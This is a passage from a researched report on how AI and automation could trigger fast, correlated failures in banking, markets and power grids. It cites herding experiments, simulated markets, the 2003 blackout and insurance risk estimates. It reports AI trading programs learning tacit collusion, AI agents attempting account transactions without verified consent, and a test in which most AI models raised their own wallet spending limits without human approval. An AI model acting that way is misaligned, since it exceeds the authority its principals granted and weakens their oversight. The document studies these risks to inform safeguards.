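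Borrowing can turn the first fall into a cascade. A fund might own $100 million of shares, bought with $20 million of its own money and $80 million it borrowed. Its lender lets it hold shares worth up to five times its own money. If prices fall 2 per cent, the shares are worth $98 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $18 million. It can now hold only $90 million of shares, so it has to sell $8 million. A 2 per cent fall has forced it to sell about 8 per cent of its shares, and those sales push prices down for every other fund that has borrowed. Barr also warned that heavy borrowing by hedge funds could lead to rapid, cascading sales, according to TNOnline's *Fed*.

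If each 1 per cent fall causes sales that lower the price by a further m per cent, then

total fall = first fall / (1 − m)

If each fall in prices triggers selling that causes a further fall m times as large, then with m at 0.5, a first fall of 2 per cent grows to 4 per cent in total. With m at 0.9 it grows to 20 per cent, and if m reaches 1, prices keep falling until something else stops them. Similar AI traders could make the first fall larger, because more of them sell at once, and could also raise m if they react to falling prices in the same way.

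British pension funds went through a similar wave of selling in September 2022 without AI. Many had used similar strategies that involved borrowing against government bonds. When bond prices fell sharply after the government's budget announcement on 23 September, the funds needed cash, so they sold bonds, which lowered prices further. On 28 September the Bank of England said it would buy up to £65 billion of bonds, and it ended up buying about £19 billion. The Bank had five days to understand the problem and act, which it would not have if programs did the same selling within minutes.

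### Language models as investors

Economists call it herding when investors ignore their own information and copy others. This can be sensible. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be good or bad, and each investor gets a private clue that is right 70 per cent of the time. The third investor gets a clue that the asset is bad, but has watched the first two buy, which suggests that both of them got clues that it is good. Together, the three clues make it 70 per cent likely that the asset is good, so the third investor buys too. Later investors can reason the same way, so their own clues no longer affect what they do. The first two clues are both wrong 9 per cent of the time, and then the whole crowd is wrong. In a real market, earlier purchases also raise the price, which makes copying less attractive.

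Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, put language models in the place of the human investors in classic herding experiments. One of these had originally tested financial professionals. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the main results:

| | Language models | Financial professionals |
|---|---|---|
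| Followed their own clue | 61–97% of the time | 46–51% |
| Decisions in which a cascade of copying appeared | 0–9% | About 20% |

Hansen and Lee conclude that AI investment advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by people following the crowd. This is the best evidence against the idea that AI traders will inevitably herd, but it covers only herding that results from traders copying one another. Each investor in the experiment had private information, whereas trading programs at different firms often read the same news and prices. If programs rely only on their own information and that information is identical, they will all make the same trade. If the information were false, this would be a common-cause failure, and it would move prices as much as copying does.

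The models' behaviour also depended on their instructions. Hansen and Lee could induce them to herd when herding was profitable, and in other versions of the experiment the models showed some human biases. Profitable herding may help prices reflect information sooner, but a bank that has to survive the worst days loses as much whether the herding is rational or not. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* makes the same point. Market stress is the condition that matters most here, and the paper adds that no experiment has tested whether AI agents herd more under it.

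Economic theory doesn't settle the question either. Liu noted in slides on *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* that AI might have fewer human biases because it is software, or might have learned those biases from people.

### Simulated markets and funds

Other researchers have let language models trade with each other, so prices respond to their trades. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes from such simulations that many kinds of market behaviour are possible and that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form. Models that try to maximise their earnings can use sophisticated methods, but they may also make prices more volatile. This result is less reassuring than Hansen and Lee's but compatible with it. A trader who ignores the crowd can still help create a bubble, for instance by buying because prices have been rising.

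The danger is smaller when AI traders have different goals. In a 2025 simulation by the economist Alejandro Lopez-Lira, language models generally kept to the strategies he gave them, such as buying cheap shares, following trends or standing ready to trade with anyone. Copies of one model can therefore take opposite sides of a trade if their owners have different goals, as real investors do. A pension fund may hold shares for decades, while a high-frequency trader may hold them for less than a second. But different goals don't help if all the copies misread the same news in the same way.

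*Ex Machina* compares language models with Q-learning programs, an older kind of AI that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Both played investors deciding when to withdraw from a mutual fund. The fund has to sell assets cheaply to pay investors who leave early, and those who stay bear the loss, so each investor does best by doing what the others do.

The Q-learning programs coordinated with each other but tended to withdraw too early, which made the fund more fragile. The language models made choices closer to what economic theory predicts, but they had different beliefs, so they coordinated less well. Poor coordination could help in a panic, because some investors would stay when others left, but it could also stop investors from agreeing to stay in a sound fund.

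A safeguard that works on one kind of AI may not work on another. Swing pricing, an existing safeguard for funds, charges the cost of withdrawals to the investors who leave. The researchers told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) that the two kinds of AI would probably not respond to it in the same way. They also warned that a group of AIs can produce a bad outcome even if each one behaves well alone.

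All these simulated markets are far simpler than real ones. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), which also studies simulated agents, says its results are not forecasts of real crises.

### Algorithms that learn the same habits

According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), Barr cited research showing that some self-learning algorithms can learn to collude or manipulate prices without anyone telling them to. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several Q-learning trading programs had better information than everyone else. When such traders compete, each trades heavily on its information, and the price soon reflects it. The programs instead learned to trade cautiously and earned higher profits as a group, although they couldn't communicate.

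The programs did this in two ways. In markets with little random trading, a program could tell from the price when a rival had traded too heavily, and the programs learned to respond by trading heavily themselves, which made restraint more profitable. In markets with a lot of random trading, prices were too noisy to show what a rival had done. There, a program that traded heavily and lost money through bad luck tended to drop the strategy for good. A program that had good luck would later try the strategy again and correct its estimate. As a result, all the programs became too cautious.

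The experiment suggests that trading programs with no shared data or instructions can pick up the same bias because they learn by the same method. Buying a program from a different supplier would not remove a bias of this kind. When informed traders hold back, prices also contain less information and large orders become harder to absorb. The behavior in the experiment is not simultaneous selling, however, and the experiment doesn't show that such programs would cause a crash.

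### Silicon Valley Bank in an hour

Banks lend out or invest most of the money that customers deposit, so even a sound bank can't repay everyone at once. When many customers withdraw together, the bank uses up its cash and then has to borrow or sell investments quickly. Selling at a loss weakens the bank, which gives the remaining customers more reason to withdraw.

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, had a bank run in March 2023. On 8 March it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. The next day customers withdrew about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of all deposits. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, but regulators closed it that morning. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* notes that smartphone banking and social media had already made this run much faster, and that software acting for customers would also remove human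 reaction time.

The table shows what happens when $42 billion leaves at a steady rate over three periods. The ten-hour day and the $14 billion of cash are assumptions.

| Time taken to withdraw $42 billion | Withdrawals per minute | How long $14 billion of cash lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $70 million | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 hour | $700 million | 20 minutes |
| 10 minutes | $4.2 billion | 3 minutes 20 seconds |

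If the next day's $100 billion left within one hour, the cash would last less than six minutes. A bank's managers can call the central bank and arrange a loan in three hours, but after 20 minutes they might still be checking whether the withdrawals are real.

In Barr's scenario, AI agents detect higher interest rates elsewhere or signs of trouble and move a customer's money immediately. According to Infobae, customers have until now had to order each transfer themselves. Barr said that if many customers use similar agents, a run could unfold in minutes, faster than banks can manage their cash or regulators can step in.

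Such a run could also begin with a mistake. Suppose a million customers each keep $20,000 at a healthy bank and use the same agent, which confuses the bank with a failing one with a similar name. The agent would withdraw $20 billion. The bank might then have to sell bonds at a loss, and even agents that had made no mistake would see a bank in real trouble.

### Would customers' agents run?

Silicon Valley Bank was unusually exposed to a run because about 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured. The US government insures deposits up to $250,000 per customer at each bank. A saver with $20,000 is fully insured, so a well-designed agent would have little reason to move the money for safety. Agents that manage cash for companies would be more dangerous, because companies often keep millions in one account.

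Insured savers would still have a reason to move their money for a better interest rate. Moving $20,000 from an account that pays 1 per cent to one that pays 4 per cent earns an extra $600 a year, but many people never get round to it. An AI agent would do it straight away. Banks rely on this inertia. If many savers used agents, a bank could lose many of its deposits on the day a rival raised its rate, even if nobody doubted that the bank was sound. Savers would benefit, and banks would have to hold more cash or pay more interest.

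Barr said large banks had already found AI agents attempting transactions in customers' accounts when the bank couldn't verify the agent or the customer's consent. He didn't name the banks or say how often this happened, and an attempt doesn't mean that money left an account. He wants strict authentication, explicit consent for each action and technical limits on what agents can do.

Those limits have to be outside the agent's control. BTC-ECHO reports a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on digital wallets from the company Circle without human approval. According to the same article, AI systems have made more than 138 million transactions through x402, a payment system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, mostly tiny payments for computing power or access to AI models. There is no evidence yet that agents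 move enough money to endanger a bank.

A bank could also delay or cap transfers by AI agents, much as a circuit breaker pauses trading. But customers may need the money to pay wages or rent, and news of a cap could frighten people who weren't planning to withdraw anything. A rule that applied to every bank at all times wouldn't suggest that a particular bank was in trouble.

### How much financial firms rely on AI now

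Central banks have found widespread use of AI, but little evidence that it makes large financial decisions without people. In late 2024 the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published a survey in which 75 per cent of financial firms said they used AI. About 55 per cent of the uses involved some automated decisions, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. AI has improved much since then, so these figures probably understate its use today. But in November 2026 Barr said that, as far as he knew, firms were not using generative AI to trade autonomously on a large scale.

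The survey figures cover many kinds of AI, including older statistical methods that banks have used for years. They don't show how many firms would buy or sell the same thing on the same day. In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 countries, listed firms making similar trading decisions and depending on a few suppliers among the possible dangers of AI, and said that authorities lacked the data to monitor them. A year earlier, a Bank of England staff blog warned that opaque trading models would make it hard for firms and supervisors to predict market movements, according to Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023). These are warnings about what could happen, not reports of actual cases.

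Chatbots could lead many people to make the same trades, even if the chatbots don't place the orders themselves. Barr said more and more people were asking them for investment advice. Naked Capitalism's *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025) put ChatGPT's audience at roughly 800 million people a week. If one in 1,000 of them asked on the same morning whether to sell, 800,000 people would get advice from the same source. Some would ignore it and the rest would act on it at different times, so a chatbot that only gives advice is less dangerous than an agent with access to their accounts.

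Several banks that used the same lending model could wrongly refuse the same borrowers, as the simulated employers did with job applicants. Barr's main concerns about AI in lending were bias and decisions that are hard to audit. A shared error in credit decisions could do serious harm, but the harm would probably build up over months, too slowly to be one of the super blunders considered here.

Official warnings about AI and finance often concern risks other than AI errors. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87 per cent of the people surveyed for the Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report named AI as a risk. They worried about cyberattacks, complicated financing and a slowdown in AI earnings that could set off a broad fall in share prices. Barr expects the seven largest AI companies to owe more than $800 billion by the end of 2026. If investors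 have paid too much for these companies, that would be a human error rather than an AI error. Radiocor's *Fsb* reports that Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, also focused on cyber risk in an August 2026 letter, although he told firms to prepare for disruptions at several of them at once.

### Faster crises and faster rescues

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, economists who study financial crises, argue that AI will make crises faster. After a shock, a bank or fund must decide whether to stay in the market or sell. Staying is more profitable if the shock is small, but if it is large, those who sell first get the best price and those who hesitate may fail. AI systems can gather information and predict their rivals' actions much faster than people can. If they all predict a crisis, a collapse that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

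The same reasoning implies that AI could prevent some crises, because the systems might all quickly assess a small shock as harmless and keep buying. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect calmer markets most of the time and worse extremes. Their prediction assumes that AI systems will reach the same conclusion. The Q-learning programs in *Ex Machina* fit that assumption fairly well, but the language models fit it less well because their beliefs differed. Nobody has tested the assumption with the systems that banks use.

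Central banks can act quickly too. They create money electronically, so a $40 billion loan takes no longer to send than a small one. The slow part is usually arranging collateral, the bonds or loans that a bank pledges in case it can't repay. Barr's review of Silicon Valley Bank for the Federal Reserve found that the bank had arranged too little collateral with the Fed in advance and couldn't transfer more in time. On 12 March 2023, two days after the bank closed, US authorities guaranteed all its deposits, and the Fed offered other banks loans against the full face value of their bonds.

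A rescue in two days would be too late for a run that takes an hour. But a bank that has already pledged enough collateral to cover its uninsured deposits can borrow as soon as customers or their agents start withdrawing money. This would work best when the run is based on a false alarm, because the bank is sound and can repay the loan once the money returns. Danielsson and Uthemann have suggested that central banks prepare lending that starts automatically when a crisis meets set conditions. This would avoid waiting for people to decide, but the lending would also have to be available at night and at weekends, when agents can still move money through instant payment systems.

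## Electricity grids: identical settings, failed alarms and AI in control rooms

A power grid stores almost no energy, so generators have to produce as much electricity as customers use from second to second. If demand drops suddenly, generators spin faster and the frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz (50 in Europe). If demand exceeds supply, the frequency falls. Frequency is almost the same across a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place and also has to stay near its normal level. Devices called relays measure both, and open switches called circuit breakers to disconnect a line, generator or customer when either goes too far out of range. This protects the equipment, but when a line is disconnected, the power it was carrying moves immediately to other lines and can overload them.

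### Three dips in a minute

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230,000-volt line in Virginia. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability rules, investigated. According to its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the line was set to reconnect itself up to three times from each end. This is usually sensible because many faults, such as a branch touching a line, last only a moment. But this fault was permanent, so the attempts produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Relays cleared each one within 66 thousandths of a second, but each time the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

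Data centres protect their computers from such dips by switching to batteries or a flywheel, and many switch back once the voltage recovers. But many in the area were also set to count the dips, and typically three within a minute moved a site to backup power until somebody reconnected it by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this "3 strikes you're out". The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand disappeared at that moment and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres, which is about the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors.

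The line and the data centres all worked as their owners had set them. This was a common-cause failure, because the sites shared a rule and a trigger. If the line had been set to wait more than a minute before each later round of reconnection attempts, sites with the typical rule would never have counted three dips. But customers would then wait longer for the line to return after a brief fault.

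The grid coped easily. Its frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage peaked at 7 per cent above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that supports voltage.

AI made no decision in any of this, and NERC did not estimate how much of the lost demand came from AI computing. Cryptocurrency mines and oil and gas sites have disconnected in similar ways. But AI is a major reason for building data centres, and with more data centres on the same settings, more demand would be lost at once. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, expects peak demand to grow by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030. Data centres account for 30,000 MW of that, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

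### When a common cause starts a cascade

The same area lost about another 1,500 MW in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a line out of service and 2,970 MW of data-centre demand disconnected at once. With less power flowing, the voltage rose, which PJM reports caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's operators saw total demand fall by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4 per cent, and restored the balance within nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes allowed by NERC's standard.

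Unlike the 2024 event, the second wave was a cascade. It also suggests that voltage is a more immediate danger than frequency. In 2024 a loss of 1,500 MW raised the frequency by 0.047 hertz. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) proposes 61.2 hertz as the upper limit for continuous operation of data centres. If frequency rises in proportion to the loss, reaching that limit would take a loss of about 38,000 MW. This estimate is crude, but voltage caused trouble in 2026 with a loss a tenth that size, because voltage rises most where the data centres are concentrated.

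High voltage did far more damage in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, when both countries lost power completely. TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* also notes brief disturbances in south-west France. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member panel, which blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, poor voltage control and generators that disconnected. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) describes it as the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. According to Digital Substation, the cascade took about 90 seconds, and restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Automation played a large part, because protective devices disconnected generators as the voltage rose. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report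 sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* reports that many small solar installations also switched themselves off, sometimes while the voltage on the main grid was still acceptable. The panel did not identify AI as a cause.

### From advice to binding rules

NERC (2026) told its members that it had issued a first alert in September 2025 because planning studies had failed to predict the American losses. The replies were discouraging. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that grid models could not predict how 77 per cent of the data-centre demand NERC examined would behave in a disturbance.

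In May 2026 NERC issued an alert at its highest level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It lists seven actions for grid companies, such as collecting each data centre's protection settings, installing fault recorders and setting up direct communication with the sites. Companies had to reply, but NERC could not penalise them for failing to take the actions. Direct communication will help more with planned changes than with sudden ones. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that these losses, and some large swings in demand, happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond, so the settings have to be right beforehand.

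The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then ordered NERC to file its first standards by the end of the year. The order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), was issued six days before the July 2026 event. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* notes that data centres had until then counted mainly as ordinary customers. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November.

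NERC's first standards will not specify how severe a voltage dip a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting. PJM expects NERC to add that requirement in 2027 and has proposed its own rule in the meantime. Under the version that Egan and Choi presented in September, a site would have to return to more than 90 per cent of its previous demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering.

Local rules vary widely. Dominion, the utility in the affected part of Virginia, requires data centres to tolerate at least six reconnection attempts of 50–70 milliseconds each, which closely matches the 2024 event. AEP, another utility, requires them to tolerate only two voltage disturbances in a row, so a site that disconnects on the third would comply. The Texas rule exempts sites that were running by 14 November 2025, so old settings could remain in use there for years.

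Another gap is that the draft standards would cover only sites of 50 MW or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). Thirty sites of 49 MW with the same settings would be exempt, but could together drop almost as much demand as in 2024. The data-centre industry's trade group told SAN that rules should reflect the technical limits of the industry's equipment and should not single out one industry. Its members have a good reason to disconnect early, since a voltage dip can interrupt expensive computing. Trading firms had a similar reason to stop their programs during the flash crash.

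### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

In the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, people reacted too late because they did not know about the faults. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that the blackout affected 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. Public health researchers Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later attributed about 90 additional deaths in New York City to the blackout.

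The trouble began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, where the control room's alarm program stopped working at 14:14. General Electric, which supplied the program, later found that two processes could write to the same data at once, and that this had sent the program into an endless loop. The software had run for more than three million hours at various sites without the fault appearing.

Failover then made things worse. When the server running the alarm program failed at 14:41, the system moved all its programs, including the alarm program that was still stuck, to a spare, which failed 13 minutes later. Engineers restarted the servers soon after 15:00, but this didn't fix the alarms, and the engineers didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working.

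Operators in FirstEnergy's control room did not know that their alarms had stopped working. They relied on alarms to pick out the important changes among thousands of readings, so they could not tell a failed alarm system from a grid with no problems. When a neighbouring utility phoned to ask about a line that had briefly disconnected, FirstEnergy's staff had seen no alarm and discounted the report.

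Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected, and their power moved to smaller lines. More people phoned to report trouble. At about 15:42, almost an hour and a half after the alarms had failed, the operators recognised that their computers were not showing the true state of the grid. The organisation that coordinated the region's grids might have warned them, but its analysis program was not working properly. An engineer had switched off the program's automatic timer during a repair and forgotten to switch it back on.

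Another major line failed from overload at 16:05:57, and events then moved too fast for people to intervene. Within about six minutes, the north-eastern grid had broken into separate islands. Investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line failed, less than 3 per cent of the demand eventually lost. In the formula used earlier, nearly all the avoidable delay was time to notice the problem, whereas at Knight Capital it was time to decide what to do.

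Besides the alarm failure, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force blamed poor understanding of the system, poor tree trimming and inadequate support from the regional coordinator. If the trees had been properly trimmed, the first three lines would probably have stayed in service and the broken alarms might have done no harm.

An AI assistant in that control room might have detected the missing line within minutes if it compared FirstEnergy's readings with those of its neighbours. But if it read only FirstEnergy's alarm list, it would have reported that the grid was normal, giving the operators even less reason to believe the phone calls. A much simpler, separate device would also have worked by sending a test alarm every minute and sounding a buzzer if the test didn't arrive.

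### What AI does in control rooms today

Grid operators have used machine learning for years, mainly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Britain's grid operator, for example, uses solar forecasts developed with the non-profit Open Climate Fix. Some newer tools use language models. California's operator has tested one that searches and summarises reports of equipment outages, and the US grid operator PJM is working with Google to process requests to connect new power plants. People decide what to do with the results.

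Much of the grid's direct control is automatic, but it isn't AI in the usual sense. Every few seconds, a program called automatic generation control compares the grid's frequency and the flows between regions with their targets, then uses fixed equations to raise or lower the output of power plants. Relays are even simpler. AI directly controls some equipment at the edges of the grid, such as large batteries, deciding when they charge and discharge. Researchers have trained AI agents to run simulated grids in competitions organised by RTE, the French grid operator. But no large grid operator is publicly known to let a machine-learning model disconnect customers without a person's approval.

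A wrong forecast can still cause trouble even if it doesn't control any equipment. If operators expect 95,000 MW of demand and it reaches 100,000 MW, they may have too few power plants ready. They keep reserves for such errors and update their forecasts through the day, which gives them hours to correct most mistakes. This protection is weaker if neighbouring operators rely on the same weather model, since they may all run short at once and have no spare power to share.

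Official guidance favours keeping AI in an advisory role. In December 2025, security agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Britain and Australia, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep a person responsible for important decisions, to be able to bypass the AI or switch it off, and to send data out to the AI instead of giving it permanent access to their systems. They say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such systems. They also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

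This guidance is sensible but not binding, and keeping a person responsible may not be enough. FirstEnergy's operators took almost an hour and a half to realise that a program much simpler than an AI had failed.

### If a model sheds load by mistake

Suppose an AI model mistakes normal demand for instability, as in an example Gartner gives with its forecast. It then orders load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers to save the rest of the grid. The table lists the protections that would have to fail for this error to cause a long regional blackout.

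| Protection | What it should prevent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A person's approval, or a fixed limit on how much the model can disconnect | The mistaken disconnection | The utility omits both, or the operator sees the same wrong data as the model |
| Power plants that automatically reduce their output | Excessive frequency | The model disconnects far more than the plants can balance |
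| Voltage control | Generators and more customers disconnecting | The equipment is too slow or has poor settings, as in Spain |
| Automatic load shedding when frequency falls | A collapse after generators disconnect | It disconnects too few customers, or acts too late |
| Plans and equipment for restarting the grid | A blackout lasting weeks | The blackout has damaged equipment or cut off communications |

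Only a limit on the model's control can prevent it from disconnecting customers by mistake. Relays disconnect parts of the grid when readings are abnormal, but they cannot block an unnecessary disconnection. If a utility gave a model direct control without such a limit, a single error could cause a local blackout.

An operator who has to approve the order can check it against the grid's frequency, which a cheap meter can measure at any wall socket. A reading of 60.00 hertz would be good evidence that the grid isn't short of power, though it wouldn't rule out a local voltage problem. The meter should not get its data from the same system as the model.

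A regional blackout is much harder to cause. If a utility with 5,000 MW of demand wrongly disconnected a fifth of its customers, the grid would lose 1,000 MW of demand, well below what PJM handled in July 2026. The error would have to be larger, or happen where voltage is already difficult to control. The later protections also work independently of the model. Relays that shed load automatically, for instance, measure frequency locally and need no instruction from the control room.

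But these protections affect one another. Disconnecting customers raises the voltage, so load shedding to correct low frequency can worsen an overvoltage like Spain's.

If ten utilities used the same model and it made the same mistake at the same time, the loss could reach 10,000 MW, more than two and a half times the 2026 event. There is little experience from which to judge whether the grid would survive that. Even if each utility set a safe limit for its own model, the total could still be dangerous, so somebody has to check the combined effect. NERC now asks planners to do this for data centres.

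The opposite mistake, dismissing a real emergency as normal, may be more dangerous. The model would leave customers connected while lines overloaded, much as FirstEnergy's operators did when their alarms failed. A limit on how much load the model can shed would not prevent this. The grid would depend on automatic relays and on operators who check information other than the model's advice. In 2003 the relays kept the whole eastern grid from collapsing, but they acted after the cascade had begun, and 50 million people still lost power.

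## Estimates of how large and how likely such an error is

No AI error is known to have blacked out a region or stopped a country's payments, so estimates of the risk rely on models and judgement instead of counts of past cases. Most include no probability, and the most detailed set of probabilities is for a deliberate attack rather than an error.

### Gartner's prediction for 2028

On 12 February 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 misconfigured AI in cyber-physical systems "will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country". In cyber-physical systems, computers monitor or control physical things, from power grids to drones. The announcement doesn't include a probability, a method, or a minimum size or length for the shutdown. Gartner refers its clients to a separate report for more.

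Gartner's analyst Wam Voster argues that AI models are so complex that even their developers can't always predict the effect of a small change in configuration. This is a good reason for concern, but it doesn't show how often such changes cause shutdowns. Gartner also says that modern power networks rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time. That overstates AI's current role, since networks do most of this balancing with fixed equations.

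People could easily disagree about whether the prediction had come true. "By 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, and the failure required might be anything from a national grid going down to a single water plant stopping for an hour. Two cases already fit part of the description. The FAA's network failure halted departures across a G20 country after a technician misconfigured a router, but the router wasn't AI. Kiro, an AI agent with misconfigured permissions, disrupted a cost-tracking tool in China, another G20 member, but that tool is not critical infrastructure.

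The probability that Gartner's prediction comes true depends heavily on how serious the shutdown has to be. The G20 includes 19 individual countries, which gives about 57 chances for such an event in three years. Suppose each country has a 5 per cent chance a year of a brief local shutdown and a 0.1 per cent chance a year of a national blackout. These rates are invented for illustration. The chance of at least one local shutdown is then 1 − 0.95⁵⁷, or about 95 per cent, and the chance of at least one national blackout is about 5.5 per cent.

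Gartner sells research and advice to executives, and the announcement advertises its security conferences, so the company benefits from the attention whether or not the prediction comes true.

### Lloyd's payments scenario

Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled a cyberattack on a major payments system that disrupts business around the world (Lloyd's, 2023). They estimated how much economic output the world would lose over five years at three levels of severity.

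| Severity | Loss over five years | Probability | Loss × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | $73 billion |
| Severe | About $9 trillion | 0.50% | $45 billion |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | $19 billion |

The middle loss is calculated from Lloyd's other figures, including its probability-weighted average loss of $3.5 trillion. The last column adds up to about $140 billion, which Lloyd's calls the expected loss. The two rarer severities account for less than a sixth of the total probability but almost half of the expected loss.

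Lloyd's probabilities are ambiguous. It describes 3.32 per cent as the chance over the next five years, but also as "1 in 30-year". An event that happens once in 30 years has a chance of about 3.3 per cent each year, or more than 15 per cent over five years. Lloyd's guide to its methods doesn't settle which is meant, because it defines probability over five years but says the expected loss is also known as the "average annual loss". The intended five-year probability could therefore be almost five times the stated 3.32 per cent.

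Neither reading gives the probability of an AI error, because the chance of an attack depends on what attackers want and can do. The size of the loss is more relevant, since a shop that can't take card payments loses sales whatever the cause. But an outage caused by an error may be easier to repair than one caused by an attack, because nobody is trying to keep the system down.

The estimated loss also depends on what is included. In 2018 Lloyd's and the modelling company AIR Worldwide estimated that losing one of the three largest cloud providers for three to six days would cost American businesses about $7–15 billion. That estimate covers business losses in one country, whereas the payments scenario covers lost output worldwide over five years. The $5.4 billion estimate for CrowdStrike was also much narrower in scope than the payments figure, which is about 650 times as large.

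Lloyd's has a commercial interest in large estimates. It handles more than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance by premium and says in the same announcement that it wants to help this business grow.

### Why past outages are a poor guide to the largest one

Losses are heavy-tailed when a few events make up most of the total. Suppose nine outages cost these amounts, in millions of dollars:

2, 3, 1, 8, 2, 40, 5, 1, 3

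The first nine outages cost about $7 million on average, and the worst of them cost $40 million. Then a tenth outage costs $935 million, which raises the average to $100 million and accounts for more than 93 per cent of all the losses. Human heights don't vary this much, since no tenth person is 23 times as tall as the tallest of the first nine. Anyone who had planned for twice the worst past outage would have had less than a tenth of the money needed.

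A common model of heavy-tailed losses is the power law. If outages costing more than $1 billion happen once a year on average, then

outages per year costing more than x billion dollars = 1 / x^α

The exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare. An outage costing more than $1 trillion happens about once in 1,000 years if α is 1, and about once in a million years if α is 2.

A short record isn't enough to determine which value of α is right. Suppose 20 years produce 20 outages above $1 billion, and the best estimate of α from them is 1.5. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.84 to 2.16. A trillion-dollar outage would happen about once in 330 years at the low end of that range and about once in three million years at the high end.

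Ian Dobson and other researchers have found that the sizes of North American blackouts roughly follow a power law. The pattern can't hold at every size, because a blackout can't affect more people than the grid serves. We have far fewer reliable figures for software outages.

Extrapolating from past outages to a catastrophe also assumes that large failures happen in the same way as small ones. Software failures that engineers reversed within days may be a poor guide to outages that last for weeks because equipment is wrecked. The records also come from years when few organisations gave AI control of anything important. If many organisations now adopt the same model, large losses could become more common even if small ones don't.

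### How underwriters rate an AI failure

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, collected 144 responses to a survey about AI failures in mid-2025. Nearly all came from underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price. In one scenario, a company's AI malfunctions, taking the company's computers offline and interrupting its business. Respondents rated the scenario's viability at 3.42 out of 5, or "plausible", and the size of the loss at 2.87, or "minor". But a quarter of them thought a claim could reach the full limit of a typical policy.

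The viability score mostly reflects whether companies were thought to use AI in this way and whether the AI made real decisions, so it isn't a probability. The size score measures one claim against one policy's limit, so it doesn't show how many companies might claim at once. The published percentages for this scenario suggest that only eight people answered, since 37.5 per cent is three out of eight.

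The association warned that insurers had almost no claims data on AI, and that many respondents found the questions hard. It also said that AI search and analysis tools were not usually connected closely enough to a company's operations to cause a system failure. Coding agents have since made that less reassuring. But the underwriters' incentives are more balanced than Gartner's, because insurers lose business if their underwriters exaggerate a risk and lose money if they underestimate it.

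The Lloyd's Market Association's (2026) full list of scenarios includes several that are closer to a super blunder, such as a failure of AI-assisted energy distribution and a systemic failure of automated vehicles. The association published ratings for only the four scenarios that attracted the most answers, and neither of these was among them. It also removed a power outage caused by an AI malfunction and two scenarios about the combined losses from many policies, without giving reasons in the list. Insurers now seem most worried about these combined losses.

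### Why many claims at once are hard to insure

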